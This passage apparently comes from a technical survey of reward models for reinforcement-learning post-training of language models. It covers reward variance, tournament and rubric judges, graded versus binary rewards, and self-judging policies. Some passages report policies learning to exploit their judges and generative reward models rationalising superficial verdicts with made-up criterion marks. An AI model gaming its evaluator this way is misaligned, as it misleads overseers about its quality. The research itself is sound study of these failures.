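Compression can hurt even when the scores contain no errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, from its *reward variance*, how widely it spreads its scores for the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gives three outputs 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 is exactly as accurate as one that gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

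Their central theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance of the initial policy}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the policy update, shrinks when the scores of the policy's responses vary less. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't recover quickly, which puts a lower bound on training time. Shrinking all the gaps between scores tenfold divides their variance by 100 and raises this bound by a factor of about 4.6. Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified type of policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. Because the variance depends on what the policy tends to write, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

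To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. They used scores from a high-quality reward model as the true reward, in place of human preferences. Five trained models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. A sixth was an altered copy of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. Training with this perfectly accurate copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training with the true reward did.

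After one pass, reward variance correlated with the improvement in true reward at 0.83, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Both figures are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, since with an imperfect reward model the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. In a separate test with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it.

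On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of a pass/fail reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. It peaks at 0.25 when half the rollouts pass, compared with 0.015 for the eight graded rollouts in the table. Under this theory, a binary verifier therefore separates rollouts very strongly on tasks of medium difficulty, and a graded evaluator can add the most where nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail.

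The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would spread out the scores of the model whose scores were deliberately compressed. Since that model made no ranking errors, most of its disadvantage should disappear. Dividing wouldn't fix a real GRM with compressed scores as easily, because it would magnify the GRM's errors too.

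### Comparing rollouts with each other

If a GRM can't separate good rollouts by scoring them individually, a developer can have it compare them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues run a tournament within each group of rollouts. Their judge model compares two rollouts at a time and scores each, using both orders to cancel any bias toward the one presented first.

A seeded tournament needs 14 matches for eight rollouts, half the 28 needed to compare every pair. The first seven matches compare one rollout, which the policy generates with its randomness turned off, with each of the other seven. The results determine the seeding for a knockout stage, which takes another seven matches and starts by pairing the strongest seed with the weakest. Seeding keeps two of the best rollouts from meeting in the first round, where one would be eliminated too early. On travel planning, policies trained this way beat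 the reference answers in 32.5% of decided comparisons, compared with 32.9% when training used all 28 matches and 27.8% when it used only the seven seeding matches.

The final ranking is converted into rewards that fall in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last, and the algorithm then divides by the standard deviation. With eight rollouts, the winner's advantage is always 1.53, whether it won easily or by luck. A tournament removes ties and the need for a well-calibrated scale, but like GRPO, it can amplify a meaningless order. A tournament helps only to the extent that the judge makes fewer random errors when comparing responses than when scoring them.

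The results suggest that ranking answers in a tournament trains a better policy than scoring them individually. In the main travel-planning test, the tournament-trained policy beat the reference answers in 41.8% of decided comparisons. A policy trained with GRPO on individual scores won 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning. This gap overstates the effect of the tournament, because the judge in the GRPO runs read only the final answers, while the tournament judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. On creative and long-form writing, which involves no tool calls, the tournament's lead was smaller but still clear, averaging 80.3 against 73.6.

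*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the comparison. Its system, OpenRS, starts from a "meta-rubric", a set of written principles for making rubrics. Given two responses, a language model not specially trained as a judge first lists the important differences between them. It then writes weighted criteria for those differences and marks each criterion from −2 to 2, depending on which response does better and by how much. Code computes the weighted average. During training, one randomly chosen rollout serves as the reference for the rest of its group, so the number of comparisons grows only linearly with group size. Requirements that code can check, such as a word limit, add or subtract a fixed amount.

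Jia and colleagues trained the same policy on the same data with three rewards. The policy averaged 68.4 on five public benchmarks with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with a version of the rubric-based OpenRS that scores responses one at a time, and 71.3 with the full pairwise version. Switching from individual scores to comparisons added more (1.9 points) than switching from a scalar reward model to a rubric (1.0 point).

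Results varied widely across the benchmarks in the average. JudgeMark-v2, which tests models as judges, rose from 43.8 with the scalar reward model to 54.4 with pairwise OpenRS, accounting for about 70% of the total gain. IFScale, which tests following many instructions at once, rose from 54.8 to 59.0, while EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, fell slightly from 82.2 to 81.2. All three rewards were graded, so the experiment can't show how a binary reward would have performed. The judge also used a lot of compute. It ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, more than generating the rollouts did.

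### Adding criteria as the policy improves

Comparisons keep the rewards within a group distinct, but further training on a fixed rubric can still stop improving the policy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained separate policies on single criteria for fiction, such as plot coherence. Performance on the chosen criterion kept rising for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

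Their method, RcRL, adds a new criterion every 100 steps, about when the old ones stop helping. A frozen copy of the original policy acts as judge, so the method needs no stronger model. For each active criterion $m$, the judge compares every pair of rollouts, and a rollout's reward $R^{(m)}$ is the share of comparisons it wins. Once there are $k > 1$ active criteria, the newest one gets half the weight and the others split the rest:

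$$R = \frac{1}{2} R^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} R^{(m)}$$

The average win rate within a group is always one half, so it can't drift toward the top of the scale during training as an absolute score can. RcRL also uses the undivided advantage, so criteria with randomly distributed wins can partly cancel out and leave only small advantages.

Motwani and colleagues give a useful account of what the judge has to contribute. Take two random rollouts for the same prompt and let the judge pick one. The expected gain in quality over picking at random is

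$$\text{Gap} = \mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between the two rollouts, and $\nu$ is the judge's probability of picking the better one minus one half, weighted by the difference in quality. If the rollouts differ by 0.1 on average and the judge is right 80% of the time, the gap is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. For a small, idealized update, the policy's improvement is proportional to this gap. A binary verifier gives eight passing rollouts the same score and can only break ties at random, so its $\nu$ is zero even if the rollouts differ greatly in quality. A GRM with many random errors has a $\nu$ close to zero, and one that the policy has learned to exploit has a negative $\nu$.

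By the same analysis, it is better to compare on one criterion at a time. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally in one overall verdict, that verdict carries roughly 1/169 as much information about any single criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, provided neither verdict is close to certain.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short stories. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred RcRL's to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The most important baseline follows *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which a judge scores each response against the whole rubric. The annotators didn't compare RcRL with that baseline, so the evidence for its individual parts comes from model judges and automated scoring:

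| Reward | Fiction: win rate over the original model | HealthBench: improvement over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, fixed rubric | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Pairwise comparisons, fixed rubric | 69.6% | not reported |
| Absolute scores, growing rubric | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Pairwise comparisons, growing rubric (RcRL) | 73.9% | 14.6% |

In fiction, nearly all of the gain comes from the comparisons. Growing the rubric adds a few points, but only when comparisons are also used. On HealthBench, most of the gain comes from growing the rubric. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of criteria. A judge can reliably score whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing a second answer, because that is close to a factual question. Plot structure is much easier to judge when the judge can compare two stories.

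On the subset of HealthBench whose criteria several physicians had validated, RcRL improved on the original model by 25.4% using only 13 general criteria for all questions. Absolute scores with a fixed rubric gave a 7.5% improvement, and the benchmark's own rubrics, written for each question, gave 10.5%.

The order of the criteria seems to matter, but with no obvious pattern. Three random orders gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0% on the fiction test in the table, all above the fixed rubric. On a second writing benchmark, the same three orders ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, so at least one did worse than pairwise comparisons with a fixed rubric, which reached 68.2%.

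A growing rubric may also help by keeping rollouts varied. RcRL's policy kept 93% of its initial entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, while the policy trained on absolute scores kept 73%. However, RcRL needs 364 comparisons per prompt with eight rollouts and 13 active criteria.

### The same policy with binary and graded rewards

Four groups of researchers have trained the same policy on the same prompts with a coarser and a finer reward. Li and colleagues rewarded programs either for passing every test or for the share of tests they passed. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a tool-using model on questions with known answers and compared exact matching with partial credit for overlapping words. In *R3S* (2026), the policy translated mathematics problems from English and was rewarded if a model could still solve them. The binary reward required one correct solution, and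 the graded reward gave half credit if the model's accuracy was well below its accuracy on the original.

Only *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a GRM as the evaluator. The GRM marked each rubric criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Experiment | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: problems solved in one attempt | 40.6% | 40.9% |
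| Li and colleagues: problems solved within 16 attempts | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| *Knowing When to Ask*: average of five benchmarks | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| *R3S*: mathematics in languages other than English | 47.4% | 46.8% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues: medicine and science, weaker judge | 34.1 | 34.4 |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues: medicine and science, stronger judge | 35.2 | 36.3 |

The code experiment is the most thorough, and its results suggest that finer rewards don't automatically help. The table shows one of its four combinations of model and algorithm, in which the graded reward led early in training and then lost its lead. With 16 attempts per problem, the policy trained on binary rewards scored about two points higher in all four combinations. Li and colleagues also tried using the share of tests passed as the reward for the first third of training and then switching to the binary reward. This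 ended up level with using binary rewards throughout.

The problem was that programs passing more tests were often no closer to being correct. A lack of distinct grades wasn't the cause, since 77.5% of the groups with any spread had at least three different rewards. One problem asks, for each number in a grid, for the product of all the others modulo 12345. A program that multiplies everything into one enormous number and then divides passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. A program with the right approach but a bug passes fewer, so the graded reward pushes the policy toward the first program's approach, which is too slow to pass every test.

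Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which no rollout passed every test. A binary reward gives no signal for these groups of rollouts. A graded reward based on the number of tests passed gave plenty, but updating on it barely changed the probability of a known correct program. In 57% of the groups, the update favored a program with a fundamentally wrong approach and penalized one that needed only a small fix. This percentage is approximate because a language model classified the programs. A GRM that reads the code might recognize the nearly correct program, which a count of passed tests can't do, but the experiment didn't include a GRM.

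The other two tasks with known answers offer little more support for graded rewards. In *Knowing When to Ask*, partial credit raised scores on two of the five benchmarks by 1.2 and 1.8 points, so the other three must have lost about two points combined. The final tests counted only exact matches, which favors the binary reward. *R3S* attributes its result to noise, because a few attempts at each translated problem give an unreliable estimate of accuracy, whereas a single correct solution is good evidence that the translation kept the necessary information.

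Graded rewards did better than true/false verdicts on medical and scientific questions, which have no single correct answer. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the 0–10 scale did better in seven of eight comparisons. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it did better in only three of eight. The scale made ties between responses rarer in every setting. Measured against the majority vote of three larger models, the stronger judge's 0–10 scores were less accurate than its true/false verdicts, yet they trained better policies. This fits the idea that separating responses matters as well as ranking them correctly, although the gains averaged only about one point.

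That comparison probably understates the difference between a graded reward and a single pass/fail verdict. The true/false judge marked each criterion separately, so the weighted sum of its marks was already a graded reward. A reward that required every criterion to be true would have left far more groups without a signal, as it did for the heart questions.

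## How generative reward models are trained

Many of the judges in these experiments were general-purpose models working from a prompt. Developers can also train a GRM specifically to judge. People can easily say which of two responses they prefer, and public datasets contain tens of thousands of these choices, but hardly any dataset contains an ideal critique of each response or the exact score it deserves. Developers therefore usually ignore the text of the evaluation during training and reward only the verdict, giving 1 if it matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't.

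The same kind of reward works well for mathematics, where a policy rarely reaches the right number by accident. But *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GRM only chooses between two responses, so it can easily reach the right verdict with an unreliable critique. A guess is right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces the critique that came before it.

### From preferences to grades

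A label that only marks which of two responses is better can still teach a model to give numerical scores, because it determines which score should be higher. In 2025, Zijun Liu and colleagues used such labels to train DeepSeek-GRM, a specialized judge, to write its own "principles" for each request, critique the responses against them, and score each one. They first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on sampled evaluations, leaving out those that ranked the responses wrongly. Then, during reinforcement learning, an evaluation earned a positive reward if it gave the preferred response the highest score, and a negative reward otherwise.

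Each sampled evaluation can use different principles, so combining several covers more considerations. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model to filter out weak evaluations before the vote, which helped more than extra votes alone.

DeepSeek-GRM generates its principles with the responses as part of its input, so its standard can change with the responses. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) have the GRM write its criteria from the request alone and then score every response against the same list. In a preliminary test with the general-purpose model Qwen3-Max, using one list instead of writing new criteria for each response raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per request, 1.0 point on one with four, and 1.5 points on one with six. This fits their view that a shared standard matters more when there are more responses to compare, although the three benchmarks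 also differ in other ways.

Their own model, CE-RM-4B, has 4 billion parameters and scores responses from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Hu and colleagues found that with finer steps, such as 0.1, the scores often had little to do with the evidence in the critique. During training, the GRM writes four lists of criteria for each request. With each list, it evaluates the preferred response $n = 2$ times and the rejected response twice as well. If $s^c_j$ and $s^r_k$ are the resulting scores, the list earns

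$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j,k} \mathbf{1}[\,s^c_j > s^r_k\,]$$

The list's reward is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. Suppose the preferred response gets an 8 and a 7, while the rejected response gets a 7.5 and a 6. The preferred response wins three of the four comparisons, so the list earns 0.75. Each evaluation also earns its own reward. The 8 beats both rejected scores and earns 1, while the 7 beats only one of them and earns 0.5. For the rejected response, the 6 is below both preferred scores and earns 1, while the 7.5 is below only one of them and earns 0.5.

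A single binary label thus yields graded rewards for training the GRM itself. These rewards favor consistent evaluations, because scores that vary widely lose comparisons. When Hu and colleagues scored the same response four times with the same criteria, the scores had a variance of 0.62 for the untrained model and 0.18 for CE-RM-4B.

However, the labels don't show how far apart two scores should be. A GRM that gives preferred responses 7.5 and rejected ones 7 gets the same reward as a GRM that gives them 9 and 4. Ties get no reward, so the GRM learns to leave at least half a point between the two scores, but the reward doesn't encourage it to use more of the scale. Razin and colleagues' theory implies that such small gaps can slow down policy training even if the ranking is perfect. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a few responses with reliable human scores to anchor the scale, but leave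 this for future work.

In one study, reinforcement learning needed only about 5,700 preference pairs, drawn from a public set of 80,000. The researchers first kept the pairs that an untrained 4-billion-parameter model ranked correctly at most 60% of the time. After balancing the types of task, they had Qwen3-Max write three lists of criteria for each request and score both responses three times with each list. They kept a pair if at least one list led to the right order every time. This removes mislabeled pairs, but probably also pairs where people had good reasons for a preference that Qwen3-Max couldn't reproduce.

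CE-RM-4B averaged 77.4% across five judge benchmarks, and 80.2% when Hu and colleagues averaged four scores per response. On RewardBench it scored 89.0%, compared with 86.0% for DeepSeek-GRM, which is almost seven times larger and was trained on 237,000 examples. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because CE-RM-4B started from a more recent base model.

One of Hu and colleagues' tests suggests that most of the improvement came from better scoring, although they emphasize training the criteria. Before reinforcement learning, the GRM averaged 76.5% on three benchmarks. The fully trained GRM reached 80.0% with criteria written by the earlier version and 81.1% with its own. About three quarters of the gain therefore didn't require better criteria.

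A shared list of criteria did seem to help when the GRM trained a policy. Hu and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight rollouts to train Qwen3-8B, which initially scored 66.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests where a language model judges the responses. The policy reached 77.6 with CE-RM-4B as the evaluator, compared with 72.1 with a similar GRM that wrote separate criteria for each response.

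### Training a rubric writer and a judge in turn

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system of two 8-billion-parameter models. One model writes a rubric from the request alone, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to compare two responses. The judge receives a reward of 1 for choosing the response that people preferred, plus a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. The rubric writer receives a reward of 1 if the judge chooses correctly with its rubric and 0 otherwise.

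The model that writes the criteria has no access to the responses, so it can't tailor the criteria to favor one of them. But its reward doesn't require the criteria to make sense to a person, as long as they lead this particular judge to the right verdicts.

Xu and colleagues train one model while the other stays fixed, then switch, because if both learned at the same time, each would be adapting to a model that kept changing. They start with the judge because the rubric writer's updates are noisier. A good rubric can receive a reward of 0 when the judge makes a mistake, and the chance of success also varies from one rubric to the next. Reusing one rubric per example keeps that variation out of the judge's updates.

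Xu and colleagues prove that the writer's updates have higher variance than the judge's, assuming its gradients aren't too small by comparison. This is a reason to stabilize the judge first, but it doesn't show that the order affects accuracy. Their experiment provides some evidence that it does. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 74.8% when the judge was trained first and 72.4% when the writer was. About 70% of the difference came from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%, and training the writer first gave better results on four of the ten. Training the judge first still looks like a sensible default.

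To use Rubric-ARM as a reward, Xu and colleagues have the policy write one reference response with its randomness turned off. The judge then compares each rollout with that response twice, swapping their order the second time. A rollout earns 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one, and 0 for winning neither. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on instruction-following and chat benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the judge. Part of Rubric-ARM's lead came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, so the lead doesn't rest only on another language model's judgments.

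### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding only the verdict can make the rest of the evaluation worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* studies a GRM that lists criteria, decides for each one whether response A or B is better or they tie, and then gives an overall preference. The researchers first fine-tuned it on evaluations from a larger model, then compared ordinary reinforcement learning on the overall preference with their own method, STEP-GRM. They tested on data from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing.

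| Training | Correct overall preference | Agreement of criteria with human feedback | Correct verdicts on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on the overall preference | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Plus STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the GRM better at choosing a winner but worse at explaining the choice. The researchers attribute this to the GRM picking a winner from superficial cues, such as length or style, then marking the individual criteria to fit. This would be a serious problem for a developer who uses the sum of those marks as the reward, because the policy would train on them instead of the overall verdict. It would also mislead anyone who reads the evaluations to learn why a policy is changing.

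STEP-GRM adds two signals during training. The first comes from a *probe*, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that receives the two responses and only one criterion. The probe isn't given the GRM's other marks or its overall preference, so it can't simply copy them. The GRM's reward is the share of its marks that agree with the probe's. If the GRM favors response A on all five criteria and the probe agrees on three, the reward is 0.6, whether or not A is the right overall choice.

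The second signal uses a reference rubric that isn't in the GRM's input when it writes an evaluation. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in that evaluation with the reference added to its input. Training gives more weight to tokens that the reference makes more likely, so the GRM learns to choose similar criteria without it. Each signal mainly improves what it targets. Correct verdicts on matching criteria fell to 56.5% when the probe was removed, and agreement with human criteria fell to 28.8% when the reference rubrics were removed.

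The probe may also be biased. It was trained on the larger model's verdicts on individual criteria, which came from full evaluations that ended in an overall preference. If the larger model also adjusted its verdicts to fit the response it preferred, the probe may have learned some of that bias.

The evidence that better explanations lead to a better policy is thin. The researchers trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without computing a reward for each rollout. On chat benchmarks, the policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM averaged 48.8 and the one trained with the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 46.9, compared with 47.1 for a policy trained with a scalar reward model. The researchers didn't train a policy with the GRM that had learned only from overall preferences, so it's unclear whether the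 better explanations improved the policy.

Li and colleagues did make that comparison for their own method, EnGRICH. They had human critiques for 12,000 preference pairs and only labels for another 48,000. From the critiques, a helper called MetaCritic learns to list the key points that a good evaluation of two given responses should make. It then checks whether the GRM's critique covers each point correctly, misses it, or gets it wrong. If $m$ points are correct, $u$ are missing and $e$ are wrong, the critique scores

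$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The GRM receives a reward of $1 + \lambda q$ for a correct verdict, where $q$ is the critique's score and $\lambda$ is the weight given to it. It receives no reward for a wrong verdict, however persuasive the critique.

When every evaluation in a group reaches the wrong verdict, the GRM revises one of them using MetaCritic's list and markings, but without seeing the correct answer. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original, so the rewards differ and the group can contribute to the update. MetaCritic also keeps learning from pairs that have no human critiques. Each of its lists receives a higher reward when it scores critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones.

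Rewarding the critiques of a 12-billion-parameter GRM reduced the share of correct verdicts based on unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. Li and colleagues then used several versions of the GRM to train the same policy for 100 steps. RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF, two earlier methods, also learn from human critiques but reduce them to a single number.

| GRM training | GRM accuracy on seven judge benchmarks | Policy on IFEval | Policy on AlpacaEval 2 |
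|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | – | 84.8% | 39.6% |
| Verdict only | 67.4% | 83.7% | 40.5% |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6% | 83.6% | 40.2% |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2% | 84.1% | 40.4% |
| EnGRICH | 70.3% | 87.1% | 42.8% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so the policy trained with the verdict-only GRM followed the instructions on 6 fewer prompts than before training. That difference is too small to show that the GRM harmed the policy. The policy trained with EnGRICH followed the instructions on 18 more prompts than the one trained with the verdict-only GRM, which is better evidence, especially since code checks the responses. The result still doesn't isolate the effect of critique quality, because EnGRICH also chose the right response more often.

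### One model as policy and evaluator

A policy improves during training, and a fixed GRM may not keep up. Moonshot and DeepSeek have each dealt with this by using one model as both the policy and the GRM.

For the self-critique reward in *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team first trained K2 on preference data to act as a critic. During reinforcement learning, the team kept updating the critic with the policy's latest rollouts on tasks where a rule-based verifier could check which attempts succeeded. The team hoped that as the critic got better at recognizing sound mathematics and working code, it would also get better at judging essays and advice, and that its standards would rise with the policy's abilities.

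DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further. Easily checked tasks still use rule-based verifiers or test cases, but for all other tasks the policy itself replaces the scalar reward model. It acts as the GRM and evaluates trajectories using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. According to DeepSeek-AI, the model's reasoning ability carries over into its judging, which makes the scores "highly robust" and reduces the need for human annotations to a small, varied set. DeepSeek-AI gives no figures for these benefits and doesn't explain what counts as a correct judgment in this training, though agreement with the human annotations is the most likely criterion.

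Independent evidence supports part of the argument. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models that solve more problems also judge other models' solutions more accurately. When given the correct answers, all the models judged with about 95% accuracy. This suggests that many judging errors come from not knowing the answer, so a policy that learns to solve harder problems should become a better judge of them.

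But being able to solve a problem doesn't automatically make a model able to judge solutions to it. Models chose the wrong response roughly 15% to 35% of the time on problems they had solved correctly, depending on the model. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a problem about the graph of a function, then praised a wrong solution and rejected one that matched its own.

Sun and colleagues reduced this gap by having the GRM solve each problem before judging it. Half of the reward depends on its solution and half on its verdict. For creative writing and other tasks without a known answer, a scalar reward model scores the GRM's own attempt. The attempt earns credit if its score is closer to the preferred response's score than to the rejected one's. On problems with known answers that the 7-billion-parameter GRM could solve, its error rate in judging fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding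 only the verdict reduced it to 30.4%, and rewarding only the solution increased it to 44.5%. Training a model only to solve problems may therefore not make it a better judge, which supports DeepSeek-AI's decision to train the judging role directly.

The reward won't penalize a mistake that the policy and the evaluator share. A model that has learned a false claim about a drug interaction may make the claim as the policy and accept it as the evaluator. Sun and colleagues' results make this plausible, because they show that a judge that can't answer a question correctly often can't recognize an error in a response to it. This evidence is indirect, since the models were judging responses from other models. A direct test would train the same policy twice, once with itself as the judge and once with an unrelated judge of equal accuracy, then count the errors that remain in each case.

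K2's updates should catch mistakes shared by the policy and the critic on verifiable tasks, where a failed test contradicts the critic's judgment. But if K2 writes in a certain style and also scores that style highly as a critic, a rule-based verifier can't correct the preference. DeepSeek-AI's human annotations could, but only if they happen to cover it.

Training both roles together could also make the problem worse over time. If the evaluator raised all its scores equally, the change would cancel out, because rewards count only relative to the group's average. But if it began to score a particular habit of the policy more highly, rollouts with that habit would earn a positive advantage and the habit would spread. A frozen evaluator, like the one in Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiment, can't drift this way. Their experiment shows that a policy can learn from an evaluator with the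 same starting knowledge, but it didn't include an evaluator that changes with the policy.

### What judge benchmarks predict

Developers usually choose between GRMs by testing them on pairs of responses with a known preference. These tests leave out much of what matters in reinforcement learning, where the GRM has to distinguish between several similar rollouts from one policy, and the policy adapts to the GRM's scores.

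*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs with a second, harder test, best-of-N, in which the evaluator must rank one response above every alternative in a list. One wrong comparison fails the case. On helpfulness questions, GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of pairs but passed only 63.9% of best-of-N cases. Generative models lost more accuracy than scalar ones from the pairwise test to best-of-N.

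Zhou and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models choose between responses. They had scalar reward models pick the best of five responses and scored the picks on other benchmarks. Rankings on RewardBench correlated poorly with the quality of the picks. Rankings on RMB correlated positively, and its best-of-N rankings generally did so more strongly than its pairwise ones. This favors tests with several responses, but picking from five finished responses is a much easier test of an evaluator than using it to train a policy, which can learn to exploit it over thousands of updates. Zhou and colleagues also did not include generative reward models in this test.

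The labels also limit what such a benchmark can measure. GPT-4 scored the responses in RMB, and human annotators agreed with its preferences in 75 to 78% of the pairs they checked. A judge that scores higher than that may match GPT-4's preferences more closely than people's, and this may have helped GPT-4o rank first.

Hu and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025) for a "notable gap" between benchmark scores and results in reinforcement learning. They attribute the gap to the dominance of pairwise judging and to poorly trained criteria. The gap also appears in their own experiments. CompassJudger-1, a 32-billion-parameter judge, averaged 56.5% on the five benchmarks where CE-RM-4B reached 77.4%. Yet the policy trained with CompassJudger-1 scored 74.7 on Arena-Hard, only about three points lower than the one trained with CE-RM-4B. Both GRMs score responses individually, so pairwise judging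 can't explain this case.

Benchmarks look more useful for comparing versions of the same GRM. In Li and colleagues' table, the four GRMs rank in the same order on judge benchmarks as their policies do on AlpacaEval 2, although three of them are nearly level. Averaging four scores from CE-RM-4B likewise raised both its benchmark accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it.

The results for creative writing are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues tested CE-RM-4B on two benchmarks of writing quality, and it chose the better text 57.4% and 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when Hu and colleagues trained a policy with it, the policy's creative-writing score on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 14.4 to 49.1. CE-RM-4B may be better at telling this policy's rollouts apart than at judging the texts in those benchmarks. Or the policy may have learned to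 write in a way that language-model judges score highly, since Arena-Hard also uses a language model as its judge. Human readers would have to compare the policy's writing before and after training to settle the question.

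## Grading chat answers

Five of the six qualities on the list in *Kimi K2.5* apply to ordinary chat, while the sixth, aesthetic quality, matters mostly for artifacts. Before a GRM can grade them, someone has to spell out what an answer must do to earn a high mark. Suppose a user writes, "I moved out six weeks ago and my landlord still hasn't returned my $1,200 deposit. Write an email asking for it. Keep it under 150 words and don't threaten legal action." Each quality could become a criterion for this request:

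| Quality | Criterion | High mark | Low mark | What code can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The email is likely to get the deposit back | Asks for $1,200 by a set date | Complains about the delay but never asks for payment | Whether the amount appears |
| Contextual relevance | Everything bears on this tenant's situation | Mentions the move six weeks ago | Explains how deposits work in general | Whether words from the request recur |
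| Level of detail | The landlord learns what is needed to pay, and no more | States the amount and how late it is | Retells the whole tenancy, or omits the amount | Word count |
| Response readiness (an interpretation) | The user can send the email as it is | A complete email | Advice on what such an email should say | Leftover blanks such as "[date]" |
| Instruction following | Under 150 words, no legal threat | 120 words, firm but friendly | 200 words, or a hint about court | Word count, words such as "lawyer" |

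These criteria are illustrative because the Kimi Team hasn't published its own for K2.5. Other developers have published theirs. Small wording choices make a real difference to the scores.

### The qualities as criteria

One way to grade helpfulness is to describe each band of a scoring scale. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a template with such bands to train a policy for creative writing. For usefulness, an accurate answer that fully solves the problem gets 9 or 10, one that helps but lacks detail or accuracy gets 6 to 8, a mostly irrelevant or inaccurate one gets 3 to 5, and a useless one gets 1 or 2. An answer that is generally on the right track still gets 6 to 8 even if it has factual errors. That seems lenient for the deposit email if the error is in the amount.

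The alternative is to list what a helpful answer needs to contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has one criterion for applying the formula and another for recommending about 150. Code could check whether an answer contains "150", but not whether the answer recommends that dose or warns against it.

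Specific criteria can also repeat a mistake in the question. One science question is about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled "emulsifiers", and its rubric includes a criterion, weighted 4 out of 5, for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. An answer requesting clarification would be helpful but would still miss that criterion.

For relevance, Jia and colleagues reserve the top band for answers tied closely to the question and put those with some unnecessary information in the 6–8 band. A program can count the words an answer shares with the request, but an answer that only restates the question would score very well. "Contextual" relevance presumably includes the earlier conversation. If the tenant has mentioned that the landlord is a family friend, a stiff legal tone would be wrong even in an answer that stays on topic. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning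 Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) add a criterion to every checklist that requires a direct answer without excessive or off-topic information, in a tone that suits the context.

Level of detail is hard to score because an answer can include too little or too much. Gunjal and colleagues tested a generic rubric with one criterion for sufficient detail and another for concision. All its criteria have equal weight, so a one-line email that leaves out the amount would still earn full credit for concision. A judge can decide which details this landlord needs, whereas code can only limit length.

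In the table, response readiness means that the user can act on the answer without further work, one of the two readings suggested earlier. Viswanathan and colleagues saw responses fall short of this in their first experiments, where training on checklists sometimes led the policy to write a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. They added their universal criterion to prevent this.

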